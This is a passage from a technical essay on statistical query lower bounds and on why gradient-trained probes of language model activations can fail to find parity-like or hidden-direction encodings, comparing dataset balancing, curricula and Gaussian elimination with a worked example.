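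*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives a general version of this construction. It starts with a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and replaces the distribution along one hidden direction with another distribution A, keeping all perpendicular directions Gaussian. Finding the hidden direction is called non-Gaussian component analysis. For a probe, one class could follow the original Gaussian and the other the modified version.

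Suppose that in the second class z equals 0 with probability 2/3 and −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each. Its first five moments are 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0, the same as a standard Gaussian's, but its sixth is 9 instead of 15. Shrinking z slightly and adding a little Gaussian noise turns the three points into three thin sheets without changing the first five moments. If the sheets have a standard deviation of 0.01, a classifier that knows the direction is right about 98% of the time, but the class means and covariances are identical, so they can't help a classifier that doesn't know it.

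Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if A matches the first m moments of a Gaussian and a few technical conditions hold, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or very precise answers. The required precision is a power of d whose exponent grows in proportion to m + 1. The modified class is also exponentially close to Gaussian along a random direction, so histograms of the two classes along random directions will look the same.

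The proof compares two candidate directions with cosine c. Averaging over the perpendicular directions smooths A, which multiplies its degree-j Hermite term by cʲ. Matching m moments removes the terms up to degree m, so the correlation between the two candidates is at most about c^(m+1). There are exponentially many directions with small pairwise cosines, so the counting argument for parities applies with small correlations instead of zero correlations.

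According to Damian and colleagues, the first degree at which A differs from a Gaussian, m+1, plays the same role as the generative exponent, so efficient statistical query algorithms need about d^((m+1)/2) examples. For the three sheets, this degree is 6, so with 4,096 activations these algorithms need about 69 billion examples.

More sheets make the problem harder. Diakonikolas and colleagues build mixtures of k Gaussian components that hardly overlap. About k·log d examples contain enough information to identify such a mixture, but any statistical query algorithm that learns it needs d^Ω(k) time, where Ω(k) means at least a constant times k. These bounds assume that all the other directions are exactly Gaussian, which is a strong condition for real activations.

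### Encodings that a small network computes

Computing a concept from the activations may take a whole network instead of a simple rule along one direction. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) proves that statistical query algorithms cannot efficiently learn some concepts that a small network with smooth units can compute, even if the probe is larger than that network.

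One hard family of networks adds up an unknown subset of the activations and applies a wave to the sum. Each bump of the wave comes from a pair of sigmoid units, one switching on and the other switching off. If the sigmoids have sharpness s, the wave has period 4/s, and s√d units are enough, up to logarithmic factors. If each query's answer is only as accurate as an average over about s²d examples, a learner needs 2^Ω(d) queries, up to a factor that depends on s and the smoothness of the queries.

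For 4,096 activations and s = 1, the sum of half the activations has a standard deviation of about 45, so the period is 0.09 standard deviations. The encoding is therefore a fast wave along a hidden direction, like the ones above. The result is still an advance because it holds for any learner architecture and a wide range of input distributions, including uniform ones. In the experiments, networks trained by SGD did no better than a constant prediction once s√d passed a threshold.

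The main weakness is the number of examples. With s = 1 the theorem applies to batches of up to about 4,096 examples, ignoring constants, and larger batches fall outside it. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, removed this restriction, along with the need for sharp units. Their construction is a continuous version of parity. For two activations a and b, and ReLU units, it gives

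(|a + b| − |a − b|)/√2,

which equals √2 times the smaller of |a| and |b|, with a positive sign when a and b have the same sign and a negative one otherwise. In general the network has one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ ways to assign signs to k activations. The unit computes the signed sum, and its output weight is the product of the signs.

Changing the sign of any one of the k activations changes the sign of the network's output, which is why different members of the family are uncorrelated. If an activation belongs to the set S but not to T, changing its sign reverses the output for S and leaves the output for T unchanged, so the product of the two outputs changes sign. Gaussian activations are equally likely to have either sign, so this product averages to zero.

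A network with M = 2ᵏ hidden units therefore belongs to a family with about dᵏ/k! uncorrelated members. With d = 4,096 activations and 16 hidden units, the family has 12 trillion members, as many as there are 4-way parities. Goel and colleagues prove that learning this family takes d^Ω(log M) queries at any tolerance coarser than a similar power of 1/d. The bound holds for gradient descent on squared loss or log loss. It covers all statistical queries when the labels are +1 and −1 and the network's output sets the probability of each.

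*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) uses such networks to prove that even a single linear classifier can be hard to find if the labels do not follow a linear rule. An algorithm that could always find a nearly optimal linear classifier could build up one of the hard networks by adding one classifier at a time. Getting within ε of the best linear classifier therefore takes either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or a tolerance of about d^(−1/ε), up to a constant in the exponent.

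The cubic label from the first table illustrates this for linear probes. Predicting +1 only when z is above 1.177 is 62% accurate, but, as with XOR, the linear probe with the lowest log loss has zero weights.

Some networks are not hard targets. Vempala and Wilmes (2019) show in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that gradient descent can match the best polynomial approximation of degree r by training only the output weights of a network with d^O(r) random hidden units, where O(r) means at most a constant times r. They also prove that statistical query algorithms need d^Ω(r) queries for some families of such polynomials. Gradient descent learns the lower-degree parts of a target much faster than the higher-degree parts.

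Their result that some one-hidden-layer networks are easy to learn is useful only when the hidden weights are small. They scale the inputs to length 1, so a unit with weights of length b receives a total input of about b/√d, where d is the number of activations. For 4,096 activations, a typical total input of 1 requires b = 64, and b appears in the exponent of the running time. Sigmoid networks with weights small enough for this bound to be useful are nearly linear.

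### Encodings that many layers compute

Suppose a feedforward network computes a concept in its last layers. The activations at an early layer determine all later activations, so they contain the concept too. The encoding at that early layer is the function that the later layers compute together, and a probe trained there has to learn this function from labels alone.

*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) proves that learnability declines exponentially with depth for networks with random weights whose units output the sign of their total input. Statistical query algorithms cannot efficiently learn such networks when depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs. In experiments, shallow random networks were learnable, but success fell sharply with depth.

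Wide, random sign layers make similar inputs less similar. If two inputs have cosine c, the average cosine between their outputs after one layer is (2/π)·arcsin(c). This is smaller than c when c is between 0 and 1, and is about 0.64c when c is small. Ten layers reduce a cosine of 0.9 to 0.015. Similar inputs therefore end up with nearly orthogonal outputs, and simple functions of the input predict the final output badly.

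For L layers, the same formula gives (2/π)^L as the share of the output's variance that a linear function of Gaussian inputs can explain, on average over the random weights. This is about 1% for ten layers and about one part in 800,000 for thirty. With 4,096 activations, merely detecting the linear part would take about 370,000 examples for ten layers and 3 billion for thirty.

*A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the lower bound to many other activation functions. With constant probability over the initialisation, statistical query algorithms need e^Ω(L) queries to learn a randomly initialised network of depth L. The proof again relies on correlations that shrink exponentially with depth.

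These figures don't apply directly to a language model. Its weights are trained, and each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so a layer doesn't necessarily scramble the activations as a random sign layer does. A transformer's later layers also bring in information from other words, so the early activations of a single word may not contain the concept at all.

Still, the results are a reason to expect early-layer probes to fail on concepts that require many further steps of computation. That computation is hard to learn from labels, but the network's later layers already perform it, so a researcher who has the weights can run those layers and probe their output.

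### Hard encodings compared

In the table, d is the number of activations. The costs omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Encoding | What makes it hard | Cost for gradient training | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of k features | Parts of the parity do not correlate with the label | About d^(k−1) examples for known gradient methods, if k is fixed | Independent, balanced features |
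| One hidden direction, information exponent k | The label has no correlation with polynomials of degree below k | At least d^max(k−1,1) examples for ordinary SGD | Gaussian activations, correlation loss, fixed rule as d grows |
| Wave of frequency ω along a hidden direction | Positive and negative stripes cancel unless the direction is almost right | Roughly exponential in ω²; more than exp(d^(1/3)) steps at ω = √d | Gaussian activations; correlation loss and one hidden layer for the bound on steps |
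| Classes that match in their first m moments | They differ only along one direction and only from degree m + 1 | About d^((m+1)/2) examples, or exponentially many queries | All other directions Gaussian; statistical queries |
| Wave applied to the sum of an unknown subset | Different subsets give nearly uncorrelated waves | 2^Ω(d) queries, with about s²d examples for each answer | Independent inputs, smooth queries, sigmoids of sharpness s |
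| One-hidden-layer network with M units | The output changes sign with each relevant activation, as in a parity | d^Ω(log M) queries | Gaussian activations; squared loss, or random labels of +1 and −1 |
| Random network with L layers | Similar inputs become nearly uncorrelated | e^Ω(L) queries | Random weights, sufficient width, statistical queries |

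## How does the distribution of real activations change the difficulty?

Most departures from balanced, independent features make a hidden parity easier to find, because they give parts of the parity some correlation with the label. The lower bounds depend on those correlations being exactly zero. Barak and colleagues used uniform inputs to test networks at a known computational limit, and real activations may be far from that limit. The main exceptions are concepts carried by weak directions, waves with a short period, and deliberately balanced datasets.

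### Rare features

Suppose k independent features each equal +1 or −1 with mean μ, and the label y is their product. Multiplying y by one of its own features xᵢ cancels that feature, because xᵢ² = 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 features with average μ^(k−1). The averages of y and xᵢ are μᵏ and μ, so

cov(y, xᵢ) = μ^(k−1) − μᵏ·μ = μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²).

For a feature outside the parity, the covariance is zero. A feature present in 5% of inputs has mean 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. The table gives the covariance for parities of four and ten features, and roughly how many examples are needed to pick out the relevant features among 4,096. With N examples, the largest chance correlation among that many features is about 4/√N.

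| Mean μ | Feature present in | Covariance, k = 4 | Examples, k = 4 | Covariance, k = 10 | Examples, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | no signal | 0 | no signal |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.001 | 16 million | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁹ |
| −0.5 | 25% | −0.09 | 1,400 | −0.0015 | 6 million |
| −0.9 | 5% | −0.14 | a few hundred | −0.07 | several hundred |

Rare features thus make it possible to detect parities that would be hopeless to find with balanced ones. With 100,000 examples, a 4-way parity becomes detectable once its features are present in fewer than about 38% of inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) note in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that if each feature is positive with probability 1 − 1/k, the computation needed to find the parity is linear in the number of features and only polynomial in k. At that bias, μ^(k−1) stays near 0.14 however large k is.

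Bias also makes partly correct guesses correlate with the label. If a guess is the product of k features, m of which are right, its covariance with the label is μ^(2(k−m)) − μ^(2k). For four features with mean −0.9, guesses with one, two and three right features have correlations of 0.18, 0.40 and 0.67 with the label, whereas all three correlations would be zero if the features were balanced.

Features in real activations will not all be equally common. If they have different means, the label's covariance with xᵢ is (1 − μᵢ²) times the product of the other features' means, so it is zero if any of the others is balanced (mean zero). Suppose three features have mean −0.9 and the fourth is balanced. The label is then uncorrelated with each of the three rare features but has a correlation of −0.73 with the balanced one, and a probe that has found the balanced feature can find the others through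 their products with it. If two of the four are balanced, the probe must find those two together, as in a hidden XOR. The difficulty therefore depends on how many features are close to balanced, which may be far fewer than k.

### A high score without the parity

Finding the relevant features is easier than learning their parity. If four independent features are each present in 5% of inputs, 98.6% of inputs contain at most one of them. The parity is +1 when none is present and −1 when exactly one is. A linear probe that predicts −1 whenever any of the four is present is therefore about 98.6% accurate. If all sixteen combinations were equally common, the same probe would be right on nine of them, or 56%.

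When Cornacchia and Mossel trained fully connected networks on strongly biased inputs, the training loss quickly reached zero, but the networks still made errors on uniform inputs. In high dimensions, almost all uniform inputs have about half of their features positive. A strongly biased sample contains almost no such inputs, so the training data doesn't determine what the network should do with them.

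They also construct labels that equal one parity on inputs with few positive features and a different parity on the rest. A learner trained only on inputs of the first kind has no evidence that the rule changes. Similarly, a probe trained on ordinary text may learn a rule that holds only for common combinations of features.

### Correlated features

Balanced features can also make a parity detectable if they are correlated. Since their means are zero, the covariance between the label and xᵢ is the average product of the other k − 1 features in the parity. For a 3-way parity, that is the correlation between the other two features. If it is 0.1, about 1,600 examples are enough to identify the relevant features among 4,096, compared with roughly 17 million if the features are independent.

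Correlation between features does not help a linear probe find an XOR, because the label's correlation with either feature equals the average of the other, which is zero when the features are balanced. It usually gives no linear signal for a 4-way parity either, because any product of three features averages to zero if reversing the signs of all the features leaves their distribution unchanged. But the label x₁x₂x₃x₄ correlates with x₁x₂ if x₃ and x₄ are correlated, which makes the search about as hard as finding an XOR.

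Daniely and Malach proved in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) that gradient descent can exploit such correlations. In their distribution, half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the k relevant features are either all +1 or all −1, and the remaining features are random. Every feature is balanced. For odd k, the label equals each relevant feature in the second half and is uncorrelated with it in the first, so their overall correlation is one half. The first gradient step makes some hidden units depend almost entirely on the sum of the relevant features. Later steps combine these units into the parity, much like the zigzag construction for a known parity.

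The theorem's numerical guarantee is weak. If we ignore constants, the error bound for k = 3 is vacuous unless the network has more than 43 million pairs of hidden units and the input has more than 10¹⁶ features. The correlation of one half is more informative for probing, because fewer than a hundred examples are enough to detect it.

*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) mixes uniform inputs with inputs whose features have mean one half. The biased inputs give a linear predictor a small advantage over guessing, enough for gradient descent to find the relevant features. The paper's model then reaches zero error, while no linear method on a fixed feature map of reasonable size does much better than guessing. But the model has a built-in module that computes the parity of whichever features the linear part selects,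 and an ordinary MLP probe would have to learn to compute that parity.

### Strong and weak directions

Some features change the activations much more than others. Let aᵢ be the amplitude of feature i and let A² be the sum of all the squared amplitudes. A hidden unit with random weights depends on feature i with a relative weight of about aᵢ/A. For equal amplitudes this is 1/√d, which led to the earlier estimate of d^(k−1) examples for a k-way parity. If the relevant features have amplitude a, the same reasoning gives about

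(A²/a²)^(k−1)

examples. Suppose 64 of the 4,096 directions share half of the total variance equally. A 3-way parity of features along these directions then takes about 16,000 examples instead of 17 million. If the three features each have a tenth of the average variance, it takes 1.7 billion.

Researchers often rescale activations before training a probe. Giving every direction the same variance brings both of these figures back to 17 million, so it helps with weak features and hurts with strong ones. Training the probe both with and without rescaling is worthwhile, since the researcher rarely knows whether the feature is weak or strong.

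For continuous activations, *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) describes earlier work on Gaussian inputs with one unusually strong direction. If that direction is strong enough, little more than d³ examples suffice regardless of the information exponent, and little more than d suffice if training also compensates for the unequal variances.

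### Gaussian activations with a shifted mean

Cornacchia and colleagues study a different departure, in which the Gaussian inputs stay independent but their mean moves to a random point, about one standard deviation from zero in each coordinate. They prove that, for a broad class of functions of one hidden direction, the correlation with that direction then almost always does not shrink in size as d grows. When the function is known, a variant of SGD finds the direction from about d·log²(d) examples, and the choice of function changes this number only by a constant factor. The algorithm finds the direction using the shifted sample and then continues on unshifted inputs.

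The cubic label from the previous section shows why a shift helps. The contributions from its thresholds at −1.177, 0 and 1.177 cancel only when z is centred at zero. If the mean of z moves by μ while the thresholds stay in place, the label's correlation with z becomes

2[φ(1.177 + μ) + φ(1.177 − μ) − φ(μ)],

where φ is the Gaussian density. This is 0.006 for a shift of 0.1, 0.13 for a shift of 0.5 and 0.38 for a shift of 1. Subtracting the mean from the activations beforehand does not undo the gain, because it moves the thresholds by the same amount.

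For practical purposes, however, Cornacchia and colleagues overstate their result when they write that "any target function becomes efficiently learnable". For the wave cos(ωz), a shift of μ gives a correlation of size ω·|sin(ωμ)|·exp(−ω²/2). If the wave's period is one standard deviation, this is below 2 × 10⁻⁸ for every shift. Such small numbers are not visible in the theorem because they are part of its constant factor.

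### Staircases

Biased features help because they add lower-order parts to the parity. Writing each feature as xᵢ = μ + zᵢ, where zᵢ has mean zero, turns an XOR into

x₁x₂ = μ² + μ(z₁ + z₂) + z₁z₂.

The terms μz₁ and μz₂ lead a learner to the two features, and it can then learn their product. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes this as turning a single product into a staircase. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, introduced the term for functions whose high-order products can be reached through a chain of lower-order ones. Consider two numerical targets on balanced, independent features:

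- the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄;
- the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The parity and the staircase depend on the same four features. Initially, the part of a hidden unit's gradient that reveals the parity has size about d^(−3/2), where d is the number of features. For 4,096 features, that is about 1/262,000. For the staircase, the term x₁ produces a gradient that does not shrink with d, so the unit's output soon correlates with x₁. The term x₁x₂ then produces a similarly large gradient for the weight on x₂, and the unit learns the remaining features in the same way.

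*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures the difficulty of such functions by their leap. Each function can be written as a sum of products of features. If the products are taken one at a time, each adds some number of features that did not appear in the earlier ones. The leap is the largest number added at any step, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase, 2 for x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ and 4 for the parity.

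"SGD learning on neural networks: leap complexity and saddle-to-saddle dynamics" conjectures that ordinary networks trained by SGD on squared loss learn a function of leap L in about d^max(L−1,1) steps with fresh examples. For 4,096 features, that is about 4,000 steps for the staircase and 69 billion for the parity, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper proves a version of this for two-layer networks whose layers are trained separately, on a class of functions of Gaussian inputs. In one experiment, a network with 100 input features learned a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 of them, each product containing the previous one. The error dropped as the network found each product in turn, with long plateaus between drops.

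*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) covers the easiest case, a leap of 1. It proves that this leap is necessary for wide two-layer networks to learn from a number of examples proportional to d. It is also sufficient, apart from some degenerate functions whose coefficients have special symmetries. The same paper shows that a linear method on fixed features needs about d³ examples for both x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Joshi and colleagues attribute the networks' advantage on staircases to adaptive queries, since a learner that chose all its correlational queries in advance would need about d⁴ of them for the four-step staircase, as many as for the parity. A probe that trains only the output weights of a random hidden layer would therefore fail to learn the staircase too.

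### Why a probe's label may lack the lower steps

A probe's label is usually the concept alone. If the concept is a balanced 4-way parity, the label contains none of the products x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ that make the staircase easy to learn. Changing the loss does not lower the leap, because only correlations matter when a label has two values.

Many concepts with two values nevertheless contain their own lower steps. A label that is positive only when four balanced features are all present has a correlation of 1/8 with each of them. A label that equals x₂ when x₁ is +1 and x₃ when x₁ is −1 can be written as

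½(x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃),

which has leap 1. Conjunctions, majority votes and conditional rules like this one all have linear parts that lead a probe to the relevant features. A large leap requires all the low-order correlations to cancel, as they do in a parity. That makes such encodings unusual among simple logical rules, though a network could still have a reason to form one.

A researcher can sometimes supply the missing steps as extra labels. If x₁x₂ is a concept with known labels, one probe can learn both x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃x₄ with a shared hidden layer. By the same reasoning as for the sum of the two products, the leap falls from 4 to 2. A researcher who doesn't know which concepts are related could train one probe on many concepts at once and compare it with separate probes to see whether any concepts serve as steps for others. The theorems concern a single output, so extending them to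 probes with several outputs is an inference.

### Mixed inputs and curricula

A dataset may contain only a few inputs that make a parity easy to detect. Suppose 1% of examples are biased, with independent features of mean −0.9, and the rest have balanced features. The difference between relevant and irrelevant features in their average product with a 4-way parity label is 0.14 in the biased examples but only 0.0014 across the whole dataset, so finding the relevant features takes about 8 million examples. A few hundred biased examples would suffice on their own, and a dataset of 100,000 contains about a thousand, so training on those first avoids the dilution.

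*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves that the order of training inputs can matter. An input is sparse if few of its features are negative, so the method can select sparse inputs by counting negative features, without knowing the target. It trains the first layer on the sparse inputs alone, then the second layer on all inputs. The number of steps in the first phase depends on μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1), the same quantity that gives the covariance above. If fewer than about one input in d⁴ is sparse, this schedule needs about d steps for a parity of fixed size, while noisy SGD on shuffled data needs at least about d² steps for parities of six or more features.

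For 4,096 features, one in d⁴ is one example in 280 trillion, so the proven separation does not directly apply to probe datasets. Abbe and colleagues also found a benefit in experiments under less extreme conditions. Cornacchia and Mossel let the learner request inputs with any chosen bias. They prove that training on biased inputs and then on uniform ones learns parities of any even size k with a polynomial amount of computation, where the exponent does not depend on k. Their experiments included 20-way parities of 100 features.

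Choosing the easy examples is the harder part for a probe. Counting negative features identifies them when the features are coordinates of the input, but features in activations may lie along unknown directions. A researcher could use a rough substitute, such as sentence length or the number of clauses, but it isn't guaranteed to select inputs with rare features. A researcher who can control the features individually can do better by choosing inputs that isolate them.

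### Products already present in the activations

The order of a parity depends on which features the activations provide. If a network has computed p = x₁x₂ and q = x₃x₄ and represents each along its own direction, then x₁x₂x₃x₄ = pq is only an XOR of p and q. If the network represents the full product along a direction, a linear probe can read that product. Researchers have observed directions for XORs in language models.

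This redundancy can make parities easier to learn. Ninety features and their 4,005 pairwise products fit into 4,095 perpendicular directions. Any 4-way parity of the features is then the XOR of two of these directions, in three ways. With about 4,096 directions to search, the estimate for ordinary training falls from billions of examples to a few thousand.

No network can make every concept linear in its activations. Distinct parities of balanced, independent features are uncorrelated, so 4,096 activations can make at most 4,096 of the 12 trillion possible 4-way parities exactly linear. Daniely and Malach prove a related limit for approximate classifiers. They consider linear classifiers on N fixed functions of the input, where each function has values between −1 and 1 and the classifier's weight vector has length at most B. For such classifiers to do well on every parity of k features, √N·B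 must grow like 2ᵏ, even under the favourable distribution they study. Redundancy can therefore help with products that are useful for the network's task, but it is unlikely to help with an arbitrary product.

### What balancing a dataset does

Balancing the labels and balancing the features have opposite effects on difficulty. For a 4-way parity of features present in 5% of inputs, 83% of the labels are +1. Discarding positive examples until the classes are equal in size raises the magnitude of the covariance with each feature from 0.14 to 0.24, because the difference between the class means stays the same while the rarer class becomes a larger share of the data.

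When a label is the XOR of two features, balancing those features removes the signal that a linear probe could learn from. Suppose a model's activations record whether a sentence is negated and whether it would be true without the negation. The sentence's truth is the XOR of these two features. If only 5% of sentences are negated, a linear probe that ignores negation is 95% accurate. A researcher who suspects this shortcut might build a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements and include each statement both with and without negation. On that dataset, the same probe is right half the time, and no linear probe has a lower log loss than guessing.

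An MLP probe can still find this XOR. But if the researcher crosses four features the same way, so that all sixteen combinations are equally common, the concept may be a 4-way parity with no lower-order signal. Such a controlled dataset is good for testing whether a probe has learned the concept itself, but poor for training the probe. Matching the classes on one known confound is less drastic because it removes the correlation with that feature and can leave the other correlations in place.

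The two-phase schedule of Cornacchia and Mossel suggests training the probe first on natural examples, then on balanced ones, and testing it only on balanced ones. The natural examples help the probe find the relevant features, and the balanced ones penalise reliance on the shortcut. Their proof covers independent features that all share the same bias in the first phase, so the schedule is reasonable to try but not guaranteed to work on real activations.

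### Measurements on a real activation set

Several measurements would show how far a given set of activations is from the balanced, independent case:

- **Differences between class means.** Correlate each activation with the label and repeat with shuffled labels. If the true labels give clearly larger correlations, the concept has a linear part.
- **Differences between class covariances.** Rescale the activations to equal variance in all directions, average y·hhᵀ over the examples after subtracting the mean label from y, and find the eigenvalue of largest size. For a balanced XOR of two features along any perpendicular directions, it is close to 1. For shuffled labels it is about 2√(d/N), or 0.4 with 4,096 activations and 100,000 examples.
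- **The spread of variance.** The variance along each principal direction, divided into the total, gives the ratio A²/a² for a feature along that direction.
- **Frequencies and correlations of known features.** If labels exist for features that might make up the concept, their means and pairwise correlations can be put into the formulas above.

The first two measurements are the most useful because they don't require guessing which features matter. If neither exceeds its value on shuffled labels, the data show no linear or pairwise signal, and a gradient-trained probe would have to find a product of at least three features or something equally hard. The activations may also lack the concept. Comparing both measurements on natural and balanced examples would show how much of the signal balancing removed.

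## Which methods can read what a gradient-trained probe cannot?

Most standard alternatives to gradient training also learn from averages over examples, so they fail on the same encodings. Gaussian elimination and lattice reduction are not subject to the statistical query bounds because they combine exact values from many examples, but they need clean, discrete data, and activations are rarely like that. A researcher with access to the network has better options, such as changing one feature at a time or running the network's own later layers.

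### Other methods that use averages

Chu, Kim and colleagues, in *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore*, rewrote ten common learning algorithms as sums over examples to split the work between processors. Least squares, for instance, needs only the sums A = Σ h·hᵀ and b = Σ h·y, which give the weights A⁻¹b. Class means, principal components, k-means clustering and support vector machines have similar forms. They give learning an XOR over a subset of bits as an example of a task that does not fit this form. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* that Gaussian elimination was the only algorithm they knew of that provably has no statistical query counterpart.

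Solving a linear probe exactly removes any optimization error, but a parity of two or more independent, balanced features still has no linear signal. The least-squares weights are therefore zero apart from sampling error, and the two class means coincide. Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels and finds the directions of greatest variance, which may not be the relevant ones. Running PCA on each class separately compares the class covariances, which reveals an XOR but not a 3-way parity.

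Comparing examples with each other does not help much either. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) considers queries about several examples at once, such as how often two examples share a label and have an even number of features in common. It proves that if queries on up to about log n examples can efficiently beat guessing on a family of functions, queries on single examples can too. A probe trained on averages over pairs of examples is therefore subject to the lower bound for parities.

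### Kernel probes and decision trees

A kernel probe predicts with a weighted sum of similarities, α₁K(h₁, h) + … + α_N K(h_N, h), where h₁, …, h_N are the training examples. It uses individual examples, but it is limited because the N functions K(hᵢ, h) do not depend on the labels. On average over M uncorrelated parities, combinations of these functions explain at most a fraction N/M of the label's variance, so they can fit only a few of the parities well.

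*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) uses this argument to show that a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)M examples to reach a mean squared error of ε on every k-way parity. With 100,000 examples and 4,096 features, a kernel probe explains at most 1.2% of the variance of a typical XOR. An MLP probe can probably find the same XOR, so switching from an MLP to a kernel would probably give worse results. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) gives a similar bound of order dᵏ examples for the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks whose hidden weights barely move during training. Ordinary training has an advantage because it can adjust the hidden units to respond to the relevant features.

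A greedy decision tree repeatedly splits the data on whichever feature most improves the purity of the labels. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) points out that no split improves purity when the target is a parity. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that the tree therefore chooses its first split on XOR data at random. If it chooses one of the two relevant features, the second split can separate the labels, but with 4,096 features the chance of that is 1 in 2,048. A tree that looks two splits ahead can find the XOR by checking all pairs of features. Trees also split on single coordinates, so they cannot directly use features along other directions.

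### Gaussian elimination

Gaussian elimination finds a parity by treating each labelled example as an equation. Encoding +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, in both the features and the label, turns the product of the features in the hidden set into their sum modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The unknown sᵢ is 1 if feature i belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. An example with features 1101 and label 0 gives the equation s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 0.

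Adding two equations gives another valid equation. For each feature in turn, the algorithm picks an equation that contains the feature and adds that equation to all the others that contain the feature. In the table, the digits before the bar are the features and the digit after it is the label.

| Example | Start | Feature 1 cleared | Feature 2 cleared | Feature 3 cleared | Feature 4 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
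| A | 1101 \| 0 | 1101 \| 0 | 1011 \| 1 | 1000 \| 1 | 1000 \| 1 |
| B | 1011 \| 1 | 0110 \| 1 | 0110 \| 1 | 0101 \| 1 | 0100 \| 0 |
| C | 0111 \| 0 | 0111 \| 0 | 0001 \| 1 | 0001 \| 1 | 0001 \| 1 |
| D | 1110 \| 0 | 0011 \| 0 | 0011 \| 0 | 0011 \| 0 | 0010 \| 1 |

The last column gives s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0, s₃ = 1 and s₄ = 1, so the label is the parity of features 1, 3 and 4.

Solving m equations in d unknowns by Gaussian elimination takes on the order of md² steps, according to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). For 4,096 features and slightly more examples than that, this is about 70 billion operations on single bits, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The number of steps is about the same whether the parity involves two features or 2,000.

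### What a few wrong labels do

Suppose example B has the wrong label, 0 instead of 1. All four labels are then 0, and so is every sum of them. The algorithm therefore classifies every feature as irrelevant, which reverses three of its four answers.

The damage grows with the number of examples in each sum. If each label is wrong independently with probability η, Blum and colleagues show that the sum of s labels is right with probability

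½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

With 4,096 features, each final equation is typically a sum of about 2,000 examples. Such a sum is right about 51% of the time if one label in a thousand is wrong, and is effectively no better than chance if one in a hundred is wrong.

When errors are very rare, a researcher can still use elimination by running it on different random sets of examples until one set contains no errors, checking each answer on further examples. Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, put the number of runs at about e^(ηn) for n features and an error rate of η. For 4,096 features, this is about 60 runs at an error rate of 0.1%, but nearly 10¹⁸ at 1%. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) describes a related method, which is to guess which labels are wrong and correct them before solving.

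The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman instead keeps the sums short. It divides the n features into blocks and adds pairs of examples that agree on a whole block, which sets that block to zero. Each round doubles the number of original examples in a sum, so with a blocks the final sums contain only 2^(a−1) examples. Because many examples must agree on each block, the algorithm needs 2^O(n/log n) examples and as much time. For 100 features in four blocks of 25, that is about 134 million examples, and with 10% of labels wrong, the label of each eight-example sum is right 58% of the time. With 4,096 features, the block length used in the proof would require about 10²⁰⁶ examples. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) describes a variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky that needs only slightly more than n examples but takes 2^O(n/log log n) time.

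### Small parities with wrong labels

If the parity involves only k features, a researcher can find it without testing every set of k, because multiplying the label by some of the relevant features leaves the product of the others. To find a 4-way parity among 4,096 features with clean labels, the researcher can list the products of all 8.4 million pairs on 64 examples, then look for two pairs whose products multiply to the label on every example. This takes seconds, even though the 12 trillion candidate parities are too many for a probe.

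When some labels are wrong, the two halves match only approximately. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) uses fast matrix multiplication to find such matches. Chen and colleagues put the running time of the best such methods at about (n/k)^(0.8k) when the error rate is constant.

Their own method is better when errors are rare. It runs Gaussian elimination on a random subset of about k/η features, which can work only if the subset contains all k relevant features. A smaller subset is less likely to contain them all, but it needs fewer examples, so a run is more likely to avoid wrong labels. The total time is about (ηn/k)ᵏ, up to a factor of a constant to the power k. The table compares the methods on a parity of 10 out of 4,096 features.

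| Method | Share of wrong labels | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | None | One run |
| Repeated elimination on all features | 1% | 10¹⁸ runs |
| Repeated elimination on random subsets | 1% | 3 × 10¹⁰ runs on 1,000 features each |
| Matching two halves | Constant | 10²¹ steps, ignoring constants |
| Checking every candidate | Any rate below 50% | 4 × 10²⁹ candidates |

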